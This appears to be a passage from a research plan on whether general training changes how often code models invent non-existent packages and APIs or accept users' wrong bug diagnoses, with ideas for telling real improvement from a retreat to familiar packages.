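More than one of these could be true at once. For instance, general training might help models handle users' wrong diagnoses of bugs without changing how often they invent packages and APIs on their own.

A small fall in natural hallucination after general training would be the hardest result to interpret, because the model may simply have switched to the packages it knows best. Comparing the variety of packages each copy recommends would help detect this, as would testing on tasks that only a little-known package can solve.
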